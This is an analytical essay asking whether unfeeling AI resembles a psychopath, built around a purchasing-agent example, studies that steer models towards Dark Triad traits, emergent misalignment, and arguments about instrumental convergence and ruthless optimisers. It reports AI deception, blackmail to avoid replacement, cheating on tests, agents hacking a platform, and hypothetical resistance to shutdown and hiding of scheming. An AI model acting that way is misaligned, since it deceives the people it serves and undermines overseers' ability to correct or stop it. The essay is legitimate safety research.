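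The agent's training is a more informative explanation. Human raters might reward the purchasing agent for thoughtful answers about business ethics, while a separate stage of training rewards it for low prices. It would then learn to give good answers to one kind of prompt and to get good prices in response to another. Nothing in this training requires its purchases to be consistent with its answers. Elliot had once acted on his principles and lost the ability when surgeons removed part of his brain, whereas the agent may never have learned to connect principles with actions.

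Goals can also conflict within a single task. The manufacturer wants low prices and honest dealing, and a supplier who refuses to lower his price makes it hard to have both. If the agent then lies, it may have given a low price more weight than honesty. A person who resolves such conflicts badly may still have normal feelings.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the elicitation method affects how much models' stated preferences differ from their revealed ones. A question about honesty in general and a scenario about a late delivery differ in many ways besides whether the model has to act, and the model might reasonably give another value more weight in the scenario.

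The manufacturer could test some of these explanations on its own agent. Suppose the agent almost always condemns invented offers when asked. When told to get the lowest possible price, it invents an offer in 20 of 100 negotiations. When told to place the order at a fair price, it does so in 3 of 100. Its feelings, or lack of them, are the same in both conditions, so the pressure to cut costs would account for 17 of the 20 lies. To test the effect of training, the manufacturer could reward honesty in some negotiations and see whether the agent lied less in others.

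If the agent kept lying at the same rate whatever its instructions and training, a fault like Elliot's would become more plausible. The agent would have the right information about honesty but fail to use it when choosing what to write. Even then, the remedy need not involve feelings. Rakshit and colleagues propose a system in which other AI agents audit a model's output against its values at different stages of writing. An auditor could check each of the purchasing agent's draft messages against the list of offers received, and hold back any message that mentioned an offer not on the list.

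## Language models made callous by training and steering

Elliot's operation changed his behaviour but left his intelligence intact. Researchers can deliberately do something similar to a language model by making a copy more callous and giving it the same tests as the original. The two main methods are fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples, and steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Other researchers used steering to push a model towards claiming consciousness.

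In 2018 researchers at MIT presented an early example called Norman, an image-captioning program trained on captions from an online forum about gruesome deaths. Norman described inkblots as men being shot or electrocuted, while a program with ordinary training described the same inkblots as birds and flowers.

### Fine-tuning on personality questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied the Dark Triad in people. The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain), all at levels found in the general population. They recruited 318 adults online, 277 of whom completed all the questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games.

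The best predictor of a high Dark Triad score was affective dissonance, which means responding to other people's suffering with an inappropriate emotion, such as enjoyment. Together with low compassion, age and sex, it explained about 54% of the variation in psychopathy scores among people whose data the researchers had not used to fit their statistical model. Their predictions for narcissism were slightly worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

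They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all older than today's leading systems. The training examples were items from personality questionnaires, each paired with the answer that a person extreme in the trait would give. The psychopathic version, for example, was trained to disagree strongly with "I'm a soft-hearted person". There were only 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. Twenty of the psychopathy items broke OpenAI's usage policies and had to be left out for its models. The researchers also trained opposite versions on the reverse answers.

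| Average result | Original models | Machiavellian versions | Narcissistic versions | Psychopathic versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Affective dissonance (1 to 5; a low score means more enjoyment of suffering) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Approval of harm that does little good | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
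| Approval of harm that does a lot of good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The callous versions still claimed to understand other people's emotions, as people with dark traits usually do. The narcissistic versions claimed the most cognitive empathy and lied the most. Cognitive empathy and lying were also associated with narcissism in the human study, though that study's predictions of narcissism were poor.

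The training was less precise than the versions' names suggest. Machiavellian training raised the psychopathy score more than psychopathic training did, and every dark version's highest score was for Machiavellianism. The models seem to have learned to be unpleasant in general, with some differences in style between versions.

The test for dark traits covered similar ground to the training data, although Lulla and colleagues stress that the two shared no items, so the models could not just repeat what they had memorised. A model that has learned to agree with "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught" does not have to generalise far to approve of a self-serving lie. The researchers also used a system prompt, a standing instruction, which told the models to simulate personality profiles and reflect particular traits. Some of the callousness may therefore be role-play in response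 to that prompt.

### Steering a model towards exploitation

Two months later, Lulla published a steering study with Cameron Berg, who had argued that engineers should make perspective-taking automatic. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, worked with one of the same models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

1. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one.
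2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into "features", each of which tends to go with a particular idea. They chose three features that were much more active in the manipulative answers. Their labels were manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.
3. They strengthened those three features while the model took five tests, without asking it to play a character.

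For comparison, they steered with three other features they had found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". They also tested the unsteered model with an instruction to be "a deeply Machiavellian person".

| Average result | Original | Steered, features found by contrast | Steered, features found by label | Told to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Triad questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
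| Callous or exploitative choices in 12 scenarios (1 to 5) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Callousness (1 to 5) | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Approval of harm that does little good | 20% | 48% | 46% | 40% |

Steering with the first set of features made the model much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work, with both scores rising from 2 to 4. In the moral dilemmas, it became willing to smother a baby to avoid capture and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Its answers to five other dilemmas, including one about swerving a car into pedestrians, hardly changed. Berg and Lulla suggest that steering mainly affected dilemmas in which the harm benefits the person who chooses it.

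### What an effect size of 10.62 means

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the change in the 12 scenarios. This number, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The effect of 10.62 is far above the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large because it is measured against a very small spread. In most psychology, the spread comes from differences between people. Here it comes from differences between five runs of the same model on the same questions, and the model answered almost identically every time. If you weighed yourself five times and the readings had a spread of 50 grams, putting on shoes that weighed half a kilo would have an effect size of 10.

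The figure means that the change was almost certainly not due to chance variation between runs, but it does not mean that the model became extremely callous. A score of 2.15 is still towards the considerate end of the scale, and four of the 12 scenarios account for about three-quarters of the rise. Simply telling the model to be Machiavellian had an effect size of 107.

The same caution applies to the claim that cognitive empathy stayed intact. Cognitive empathy fell by 0.42 points, and because those scores also hardly varied, the same formula gives an effect size of about 10. The claim is reasonable only if we compare the changes in points, since callousness rose by 1.96.

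### Whether deception really stayed the same

The steered model's scores for deception did not change. It still refused to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more strongly than other kinds of good behaviour.

Their other test of deception was a game in which the model knew the payoffs of two options and advised another player which to choose. It gave the same answers in every condition, even when instructed to be Machiavellian. Its answers also stayed the same when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the model may have recommended option B by default. If so, the game could not have detected a change in honesty.

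The two scenarios are better evidence because the model's answers to them could change. When told to be Machiavellian, it averaged 4.83 across all 12 scenarios, which would be impossible if two of them had stayed at 1. But Berg and Lulla counted a third scenario, letting someone's useful misunderstanding continue, as exploitation, though many people would call it deception. The steered model's score on it rose from 2 to 3.6. Lulla's fine-tuned models also told more lies in a similar game. The safest conclusion is that steering made this model more exploitative without making it more willing to deceive in two particular situations.

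### Personality tests made for people

A person who disagrees with "I hate high-speed driving" has probably been in a fast car. The psychopathic versions learned to disagree with it although they have never been in a car, and the narcissistic versions learned to agree with "I like to show off my body". We can infer from such answers what sort of character a model is portraying, but not what it has experienced.

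Psychologists trust a questionnaire partly because the answers predict what people do. The steering study gives a reason to doubt that the answers predict what models do. Steering with the features found by label raised the model's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but left its choices in the scenarios about the same. Someone who relied on the questionnaire would have thought the model had become more dangerous at work.

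Even the scenarios are close to a questionnaire, because the researchers told the model that it was taking a personality test and should answer with a single digit. The moral dilemmas may also be unreliable, because almost any disturbance might change the answers. When Berg and Lulla weakened the three dark features, which should have made the model kinder, its approval of harm that does little good doubled from 20% to 40%.

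The resemblance to human patterns may also come from the models' training text. Novelists and journalists often describe narcissists as charming liars, and a model that has learned this could answer as a narcissist would without having anything like a narcissist's psychology.

The bicycle manufacturer could get more useful evidence by steering its purchasing agent with the same features and counting how often it made up an offer from a rival supplier in 100 negotiations, because an agent that scored as a psychopath but never cheated a supplier would do little harm.

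### From insecure code to general malice

Models can also become malicious after training that has nothing to do with personality. Betley and his colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and got code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

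The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, told someone who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of the test questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A programmer who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, but one who slips the same flaws into a customer's software seems malicious. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that models learn from the apparent intention behind the answers.

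Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe three kinds of explanation:

- The model already contains a malicious character, learned from human writing, and fine-tuning strengthens it.
- The model infers a bad intention from the examples and applies it elsewhere, as Betley and colleagues propose.
- Something about the training process favours broad changes over narrow ones.

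Soligo and colleagues argue for a version of the third. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their view that a model can fit the training examples more easily and stably by becoming generally malicious than by becoming malicious only about code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the result must depend partly on the original model.

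Domingues and colleagues think that none of these explanations has become generally accepted, partly because each is based on different models and data. They also object to measuring misalignment with a single number. They tested eight models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Similarly, people with the same PCL-R total can have different traits.

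None of the three explanations involves the model losing any feelings. The resulting behaviour is not especially psychopathic either. A con man lies to get money, but the model gains nothing if a stranger hires a hitman. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed", which makes it more like malice for its own sake than the strategy of Nerantzi's self-interested psychopath.

If the bicycle manufacturer fine-tuned its agent on the emails of its toughest buyers, who constantly bluffed suppliers, the agent might learn to be dishonest with the manufacturer too.

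### Desperation and calm in Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as happiness or desperation. To get a "vector" for each emotion, they recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories about that emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

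The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same. The researchers say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence ours, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

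Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes experiments in steering with these vectors. In one test, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" or weakening "nervous" raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

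Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and strengthening "calm" again had the opposite effect. The model's reasoning under "desperate" steering sometimes looked composed while it cheated, so a supervisor who checked only for signs of panic would have missed the cheating.

These results fit the comparison with psychopaths poorly, although the effect of weakening "nervous" does fit Lykken's low-fear hypothesis. A psychopath's calm under pressure is part of what makes him seem dangerous, whereas "calm" improved Claude's behaviour. And if misconduct came from having too little emotion, strengthening the model's emotion-like pattern for desperation should not have made it behave worse.

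Other researchers doubt that the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may instead represent situations that usually go with emotions, such as having seven minutes left before a deadline. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used averages of fixed word representations to identify which of 12 emotions a story was about. This simple method was right 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, so being able to read emotions from a model's activity is weak evidence on its own that the model represents emotions. The steering results are harder to dismiss because they show that the patterns affect what the model does, whether they represent emotions or situations.

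When Anna fears that her finger is broken, the fear narrows her attention and changes what she wants to do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's patterns do not reorganise its processing in this way and so are not even functional emotions.

### Whether missing feelings explain the callousness

If none of these models feels anything, a lack of feelings cannot explain why Lulla's Machiavellian versions were more callous than the originals. Nor can it explain why one AI companion was cold and another warm, why Llama behaved differently with steering, or why GPT-4o changed after it was trained to write insecure code.

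A lack of feelings could still be one of the causes. If all the models lack feelings, that lack cannot explain why only some became callous, but it could help to explain why a small intervention was enough. A defender of the analogy could say that a compassionate nurse would not become Machiavellian after 36 questionnaire answers, because her feelings would make her resist the change. Lulla and colleagues similarly argue that AI with cognitive empathy but no affective empathy is vulnerable to becoming manipulative.

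But fine-tuning directly changes the weights that produce a model's answers, rather than trying to persuade the model, and nobody can do that to a nurse. Elliot had ordinary feelings before his operation, and they did not protect him from its effects. The models were also easy to change for the better, scoring lower than the originals on dark traits when the researchers reversed the questionnaire answers. If a lack of feelings makes a model easy to change, it seems to do so in both directions.

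Another objection is that the original models were only imitating considerate people, and that the imitation will fail under pressure. Steven Byrnes thinks present models are mild because of this imitation. Good behaviour can fail, as it did in the blackmail test, where the early version of Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without any steering. Anthropic says the released version rarely does so.

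The callous behaviour may be just as shallow, though. Llama became far more callous when told to be Machiavellian than when steered, and would presumably have stopped if given a different instruction. People with normal feelings also behave worse under pressure.

The assumption that language models feel nothing may also be wrong, since nobody has established whether they do. If they have feelings, the results could support either side. Perhaps strengthening "desperate" makes Claude feel desperate, and this added feeling made it more likely to blackmail someone. Or perhaps the original Llama felt some sympathy and steering removed it, which would support the idea that missing feelings cause callousness. Both explanations are consistent with what the researchers measured, which was the models' answers and internal activity.

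## Byrnes's ruthless optimiser and the assumption of self-interest

When researchers steered Llama towards exploitation, it became more willing to take credit for a team's work, though it had no career to advance. A psychopath who did the same would probably have wanted a promotion. He is dangerous because he cares little about other people and wants money, status or excitement that he can get at their expense. If he lost those wants, he would still not mind hurting people, but he would seldom have a reason to.

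Removing feeling from a machine removes concern for others, at least if concern is a feeling, but it does not give the machine anything to want. Anyone who concludes that an unfeeling machine would exploit us for its own benefit is therefore also assuming that it would have interests of its own and would put them first (the self-interest premise).

### Whose interest the machine serves

Nerantzi comes close to stating the premise when she describes psychopaths and AI agents as "rational calculators of their own interest". She supports this description with a comparison to economic man, or *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of neoclassical economics. Several writers have argued that economic man has the character of a subclinical psychopath, because he is emotionally shallow, manipulative and opportunistic. Others have compared AI agents to economic man, since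 both choose whatever action best achieves their goal.

These comparisons rely on different features of economic man. He resembles the psychopath in being selfish, and the AI agent in being good at finding means to an end, so the comparisons don't show that the AI agent is much like a psychopath.

In Nerantzi's own example of an agent that manipulates a market, the profits would go to the company that ran the agent, so the agent would be calculating the company's interest rather than its own.

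An agent's own interests are whatever makes its life go better for it, while an assigned objective is a result that someone else has chosen for it to bring about. Human employees usually have both. A buyer at the bicycle factory may work hard to get cheap saddles, then forget about them when she goes home to the things she cares about. The AI purchasing agent has only the objective of getting cheap saddles. If a life can go well or badly only for a being with feelings, an unfeeling agent has no interests of its own.

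Economic theory doesn't require selfishness either. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive round in circles for ever without getting anywhere better. An agent that avoids all such traps behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. But the numbers can reflect any values, so a nurse who consistently puts her patients' recovery ahead of her own sleep is maximising a utility function too.

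### A kickback and a discount

A simple utility function can separate selfishness from the other motives:

U = s(self) + c(others) + g(task)

The weights s, c and g determine how much the agent counts its own gain, the effect on other people, and success at its assigned task.

Suppose the bicycle factory can buy its saddles in two ways. Option A is to drop the saddle-maker and order from a wholesaler, who pays the buyer a secret kickback. The buyer gains 5 and other people lose 50, mainly because the saddle-maker goes bankrupt. Option B is to stay with the saddle-maker, which gains the buyer nothing and harms nobody. The factory gets equally good saddles at the same price either way, so both options score 8 on the task.

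A psychopathic buyer who cares only about himself takes the kickback. The purchasing agent counts only the task, so it is indifferent between the two options. It has no use for a kickback and gives no weight to whether the saddle-maker goes bankrupt.

If the wholesaler gives the factory a discount instead of bribing the buyer, option A scores 10 on the task, and the purchasing agent has a reason to choose it.

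| Who is choosing | s | c | g | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic buyer, offered a kickback | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | A |
| Unfeeling machine, offered a kickback | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Unfeeling machine, offered a discount | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| The same machine, giving some weight to others | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | B |

In the third row, an agent with no self-interest ruins the saddle-maker to save the factory some money. So an unfeeling machine can do the harm that the analogy predicts even though the self-interest premise is false.

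In the last row, other people have a weight of 0.2. The harm now counts for 0.2 × 50 = 10, which cancels option A's whole task score, and the agent chooses the saddle-maker again. Any weight above 0.04 would have outweighed the discount. The psychopath would refuse the kickback if he gave other people a weight above 0.1.

None of these weights has to be a feeling. In a program, c could be a number that multiplies an estimate of harm. Making the agent conscious would change its choice only if it also changed one of the weights or scores, and the change might be for the worse. For example, an agent that began to enjoy things would have something to gain for itself. If this raised s above zero, a bribe might tempt it.

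### How an assigned goal can lead to selfish-looking conduct

A machine with no self-interest might still behave as if it had some, because staying in operation and gathering resources are useful for almost any task. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

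His main example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he supposes that its utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players:

- A robot that someone has unplugged wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.
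- More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
- If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro concludes that the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", yet it wants things for itself only as a means to winning.

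The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. Humans usually value survival for its own sake, but an AI that placed no value on survival in itself might still try to survive, because it could do more for its goal if it still existed later.

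Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

He also points out that software can copy itself or move to another computer, so keeping one particular copy running may matter less to it than making sure that something with the same goal exists. This differs from ordinary selfishness, since a psychopath facing death would not be consoled to learn that an identical man would live on.

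The difference could matter if someone wanted to switch a machine off. Suppose a manager decides to shut down the purchasing agent when it still has 12 orders to place, each worth 8 points. It could avoid this by hiding its mistakes from her, which would do 50 points of harm to other people. If nobody else would place the orders, staying on is worth 12 × 8 = 96 on the task and shutting down is worth nothing. With c at 0.2, the weight that saved the saddle-maker, the agent still values staying on at 96 − 10 = 86. It would let her switch it off only if c were above 1.92.

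But if a replacement would place the orders equally well, the task score is 96 either way. An agent that gives any positive weight to other people will then accept the shutdown. Omohundro doubts that copies or replacements would completely remove the motive for self-preservation, because an agent would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The manufacturer could still weaken the motive by keeping a good replacement ready and giving the agent reliable evidence of this.

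METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviews an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This behaviour was ruthless towards outsiders but is hard to describe as selfish.

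To counter the drives, Omohundro proposes that engineers put terms for other people's welfare into the utility function, as in the last row of the table. He also proposes laws and enforcement for AI systems like those that restrain human sociopaths.

In his talk, Omohundro also considers giving the machine something like a bad feeling. Engineers who don't want an AI to rewrite its own code might make it feel nauseous whenever it thinks of doing so. He expects that a powerful system would look for a way around the nausea, perhaps by building a second agent to do the rewriting. An unpleasant feeling about one action may therefore do little good if the machine still has a strong reason to bring about the result.

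### Byrnes's argument from optimisation

In February 2026 Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. He wrote the essay as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who thinks it strange to expect ruthlessness from a mind picked at random. Byrnes agrees that it would be strange, but replies that minds don't appear at random. He argues from how an AI gets its abilities:

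1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would be doing things that almost never happen by chance. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI might search for actions that lead to the results it is aiming at, which Byrnes calls consequentialism (he doesn't mean the moral theory). Or it might copy what skilled people do.
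3. A search uses whatever means work, including lying and stealing, unless programmers find a way to prevent this.
4. An AI that learns by imitation isn't ruthless by default, because the people it copies mostly aren't.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so it can't produce superintelligence.
6. Superintelligence will therefore come from consequentialism, and it will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to stop it.

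Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms carry out the search in steps 2 and 3. Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a harmless-sounding objective into something extreme. An AI that values a person's happiness may, for instance, drug him to make that happiness as certain as possible. An AI that learns that lying is bad may in effect learn that getting caught is bad, as the purchasing agent did when it was penalised only for what the auditor discovered.

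The self-interest premise enters when Byrnes accepts the imaginary optimist's description of the AI he fears as one that lies, cheats and steals whenever this is "selfishly beneficial". But his argument supports only the ruthless pursuit of an objective, whoever benefits. He is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design computer chips. In principle he would even accept one as emperor of the universe if it created a wonderful future for everyone, though he thinks trying to build it would be extremely dangerous. To conclude that a ruthless AI would act in ways that look selfish, he also needs Omohundro and Bostrom's point that survival and resources help with most objectives.

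Byrnes thinks people also learn by finding out what works, but that evolution gave them social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. In a reply to a reader, he imagines an elderly woman snowed in with a daughter who is about to die. Nobody will ever find out whether she comforts her daughter, ignores her, or tortures her out of curiosity. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. The woman has nothing to gain from anyone else's approval, so her kindness must come from concern for her daughter. He worries that nobody yet knows how to build a similar concern reliably into a powerful AI.

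### Why consciousness plays no part

Neither instrumental convergence nor Byrnes's argument assumes that the machine lacks consciousness. The chess robot would have the same reason to avoid being unplugged even if it enjoyed every game. Step 3 of Byrnes's argument is about how an algorithm finds its actions, whether or not it has experiences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the question in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that superintelligent AI would not be conscious. They expect it to cause human extinction whether or not it is conscious.

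They think a system can plan without experiencing anything. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players without, in their view, being conscious. They also mention AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner that would need infinite computing power. Its whole algorithm fits on one line, and none of its steps involves self-awareness. AIXI cannot be run, so it shows only that planning does not obviously require consciousness. A real machine might still need something the equation leaves out.

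Yudkowsky and Soares add that "being conscious and valuing consciousness are different properties", as psychopaths illustrate. If a conscious AI killed everyone and then enjoyed its own civilisation, Yudkowsky and Soares would find that somewhat less tragic than a universe without experience, but the AI's consciousness would not make humans any safer. They would rather companies made their systems less likely to be conscious, to avoid mistreating a being with moral rights, while Graziano advises the opposite.

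### Whether these fears project human motives onto machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people who fear an AI takeover project a human desire for dominance onto intelligence. Humans evolved competing for status and mates, so our intelligence comes with a desire for power. A machine designed to solve problems need not have that desire.

This is a good objection to the self-interest premise. Someone who imagines an unfeeling machine that craves power has given it one of the psychopath's desires while claiming that it has no feelings. Bostrom warns against the same mistake, using an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, although a giant insect would have no reason to find her attractive. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could be much less like us than an alien, which would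 at least have evolved.

The objection doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because the chess robot can rob a bank to pay for chess lessons without enjoying power. But when Omohundro calls the robot a paranoid sociopath, readers may imagine fears and ambitions that aren't in its utility function.

People sometimes also object that an AI clever enough to take over would realise that its makers never meant it to drug anyone. It probably would, but like a con man, it might give no weight to what they wanted.

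### From possible goals to likely ones

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically become kind.

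But the thesis concerns which goals are possible, and critics question the step from possible goals to likely ones. Almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, yet newspapers contain very little of it because journalists don't type at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead to disaster, the goals engineers train into their machines might not.

In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values. Language models have made this less obvious, because they pick up many human attitudes without anyone defining them in code. Bostrom also described a way of predicting an AI's goals from their origins, which he called inheritance. He had in mind a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's goals. A language model also inherits something from people, though much less directly.

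*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, is sceptical of Omohundro's argument. It summarises the argument as a claim that, for goal-seeking systems like those we already have, the goal will always justify the means. "Always" is too strong, because engineers can counteract the drives as Omohundro defines them. The claim would also be wrong about ordinary chess programs, which beat grandmasters without trying to stop anyone from turning them off.

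Omohundro could reply that such a program knows nothing about laptops. An agent has a reason to protect itself only if it can represent the threat, has some way to prevent it, and has a goal it could still advance later. The purchasing agent might know that a manager can switch it off, but if its only goal is to place one order this afternoon, it has no reason to object to being switched off tonight.

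Even useful resources may not be worth taking. The agent could perhaps get cheaper saddles by hacking the wholesaler, but if the hack would probably fail and lose it the contract, it would do better to ask for a discount. Agents that are more capable, or that can act without anyone checking, would succeed more often, so instrumental convergence is more worrying for them.

Byrnes avoids the difficulty of counting possible goals because his argument depends on how engineers will build superintelligence. A critic who rejects his conclusion has to show that his two explanations leave something out, that search need not be ruthless, or that imitation can go further than he thinks.

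### Whether imitation can go far enough

One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning to train language models. Such a model might become good at pursuing results while keeping the human-like goals it learned by imitation.

Imitation gives an agent roughly the same utility-function weights as the people it copies, and reinforcement learning then moves them towards the weights in its reward. If the purchasing agent learned from the factory's old emails, it might begin with a human buyer's reluctance to ruin a saddle-maker. Rewarding it only for low prices would tend to wear that reluctance away. Byrnes and his readers disagree largely about how far this would go and whether engineers could prevent it. Imitation also produces kind behaviour only if the examples are kind, as the language models fine-tuned to be callous showed.

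The same reader argued that humans invented writing without having seen it, so a good enough imitation of humans should also be able to invent new things. Byrnes replied that language models imitate what a person knows better than how that person learns. A model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the learning in between well enough to master a subject nobody has written about.

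To explain what he thinks superintelligence requires, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Would they come out with new sciences and technologies, as humanity has developed since the Stone Age? The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep:

- If they kept whatever seemed right to them, he expects that their mistakes would accumulate until the whole project went wrong.
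- If they kept whatever worked, they would be learning from consequences, and what they had learned from human writing would gradually matter less.

If each century added as much new training material as there was human writing at the start, human writing would make up a tenth of the total after nine centuries.

Another reader thought engineers could keep adding character training, which teaches a model to behave as a particular kind of person would, so that its share of the training never shrank to nothing. An AI could also check what it learned against its existing values, as people often do. This reader thought an AI of roughly human ability had a more than 50% chance of keeping a good character, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that learning without limit needs some external standard of success, and that this standard would eventually take over as the AI's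 objective.

The reader also questioned whether consequentialism and imitation are the only options. People change their minds because of many kinds of surprises, which seems to be neither copying nor ruthlessly pursuing a goal. This is a reasonable doubt about step 2, which Byrnes supports mainly by saying that he would probably have heard of any other approach that could lead to superintelligence. Even if he is right, an AI could combine both methods, and it might become only somewhat more ruthless as the share of optimisation grew.

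A third reader compared training with evolution. Humans chose trustworthy allies, and most people evolved to be trustworthy, perhaps because pretending is difficult. He expected to have fewer close friends if he only pretended to care about them and exploited them whenever he could. Developers can watch an AI more closely than people can watch each other, so they might select for real kindness too.

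Byrnes answered that most people find lying exhausting for emotional reasons, because they aren't sociopaths. Keeping two stories in mind isn't especially hard, he argued, since people do it whenever they discuss a television plot and then the actors. A ruthless AI could also copy any act of kindness that was useful to it, so selection would not necessarily favour an AI that was really kind. If developers looked inside a model and found it scheming, training it to stop might only teach it to hide its thoughts better. He acknowledged that the ability to look inside might prove important, but did not think it justified much optimism.

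Byrnes also described results that would count against his view. He would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a capable AI by reinforcement learning alone, from random settings and with no human writing, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. It would be less informative if today's models remained kind as developers used more computing power for reinforcement learning, because what the models learned from human writing might still influence their behaviour more than the reinforcement learning does.

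The bicycle manufacturer could try something similar on a small scale by training two purchasing agents in a simulated market and rewarding both only for buying cheap saddles. The first would start from scratch, while the second would already have learned from the emails of considerate buyers. Byrnes would expect the first to ruin more simulated saddle-makers.

Byrnes thinks there is probably some way to make a powerful optimiser that isn't ruthless, because humans come reasonably close. He is less sure that engineers could copy the human case. For all he knows, becoming a kind person depends on growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

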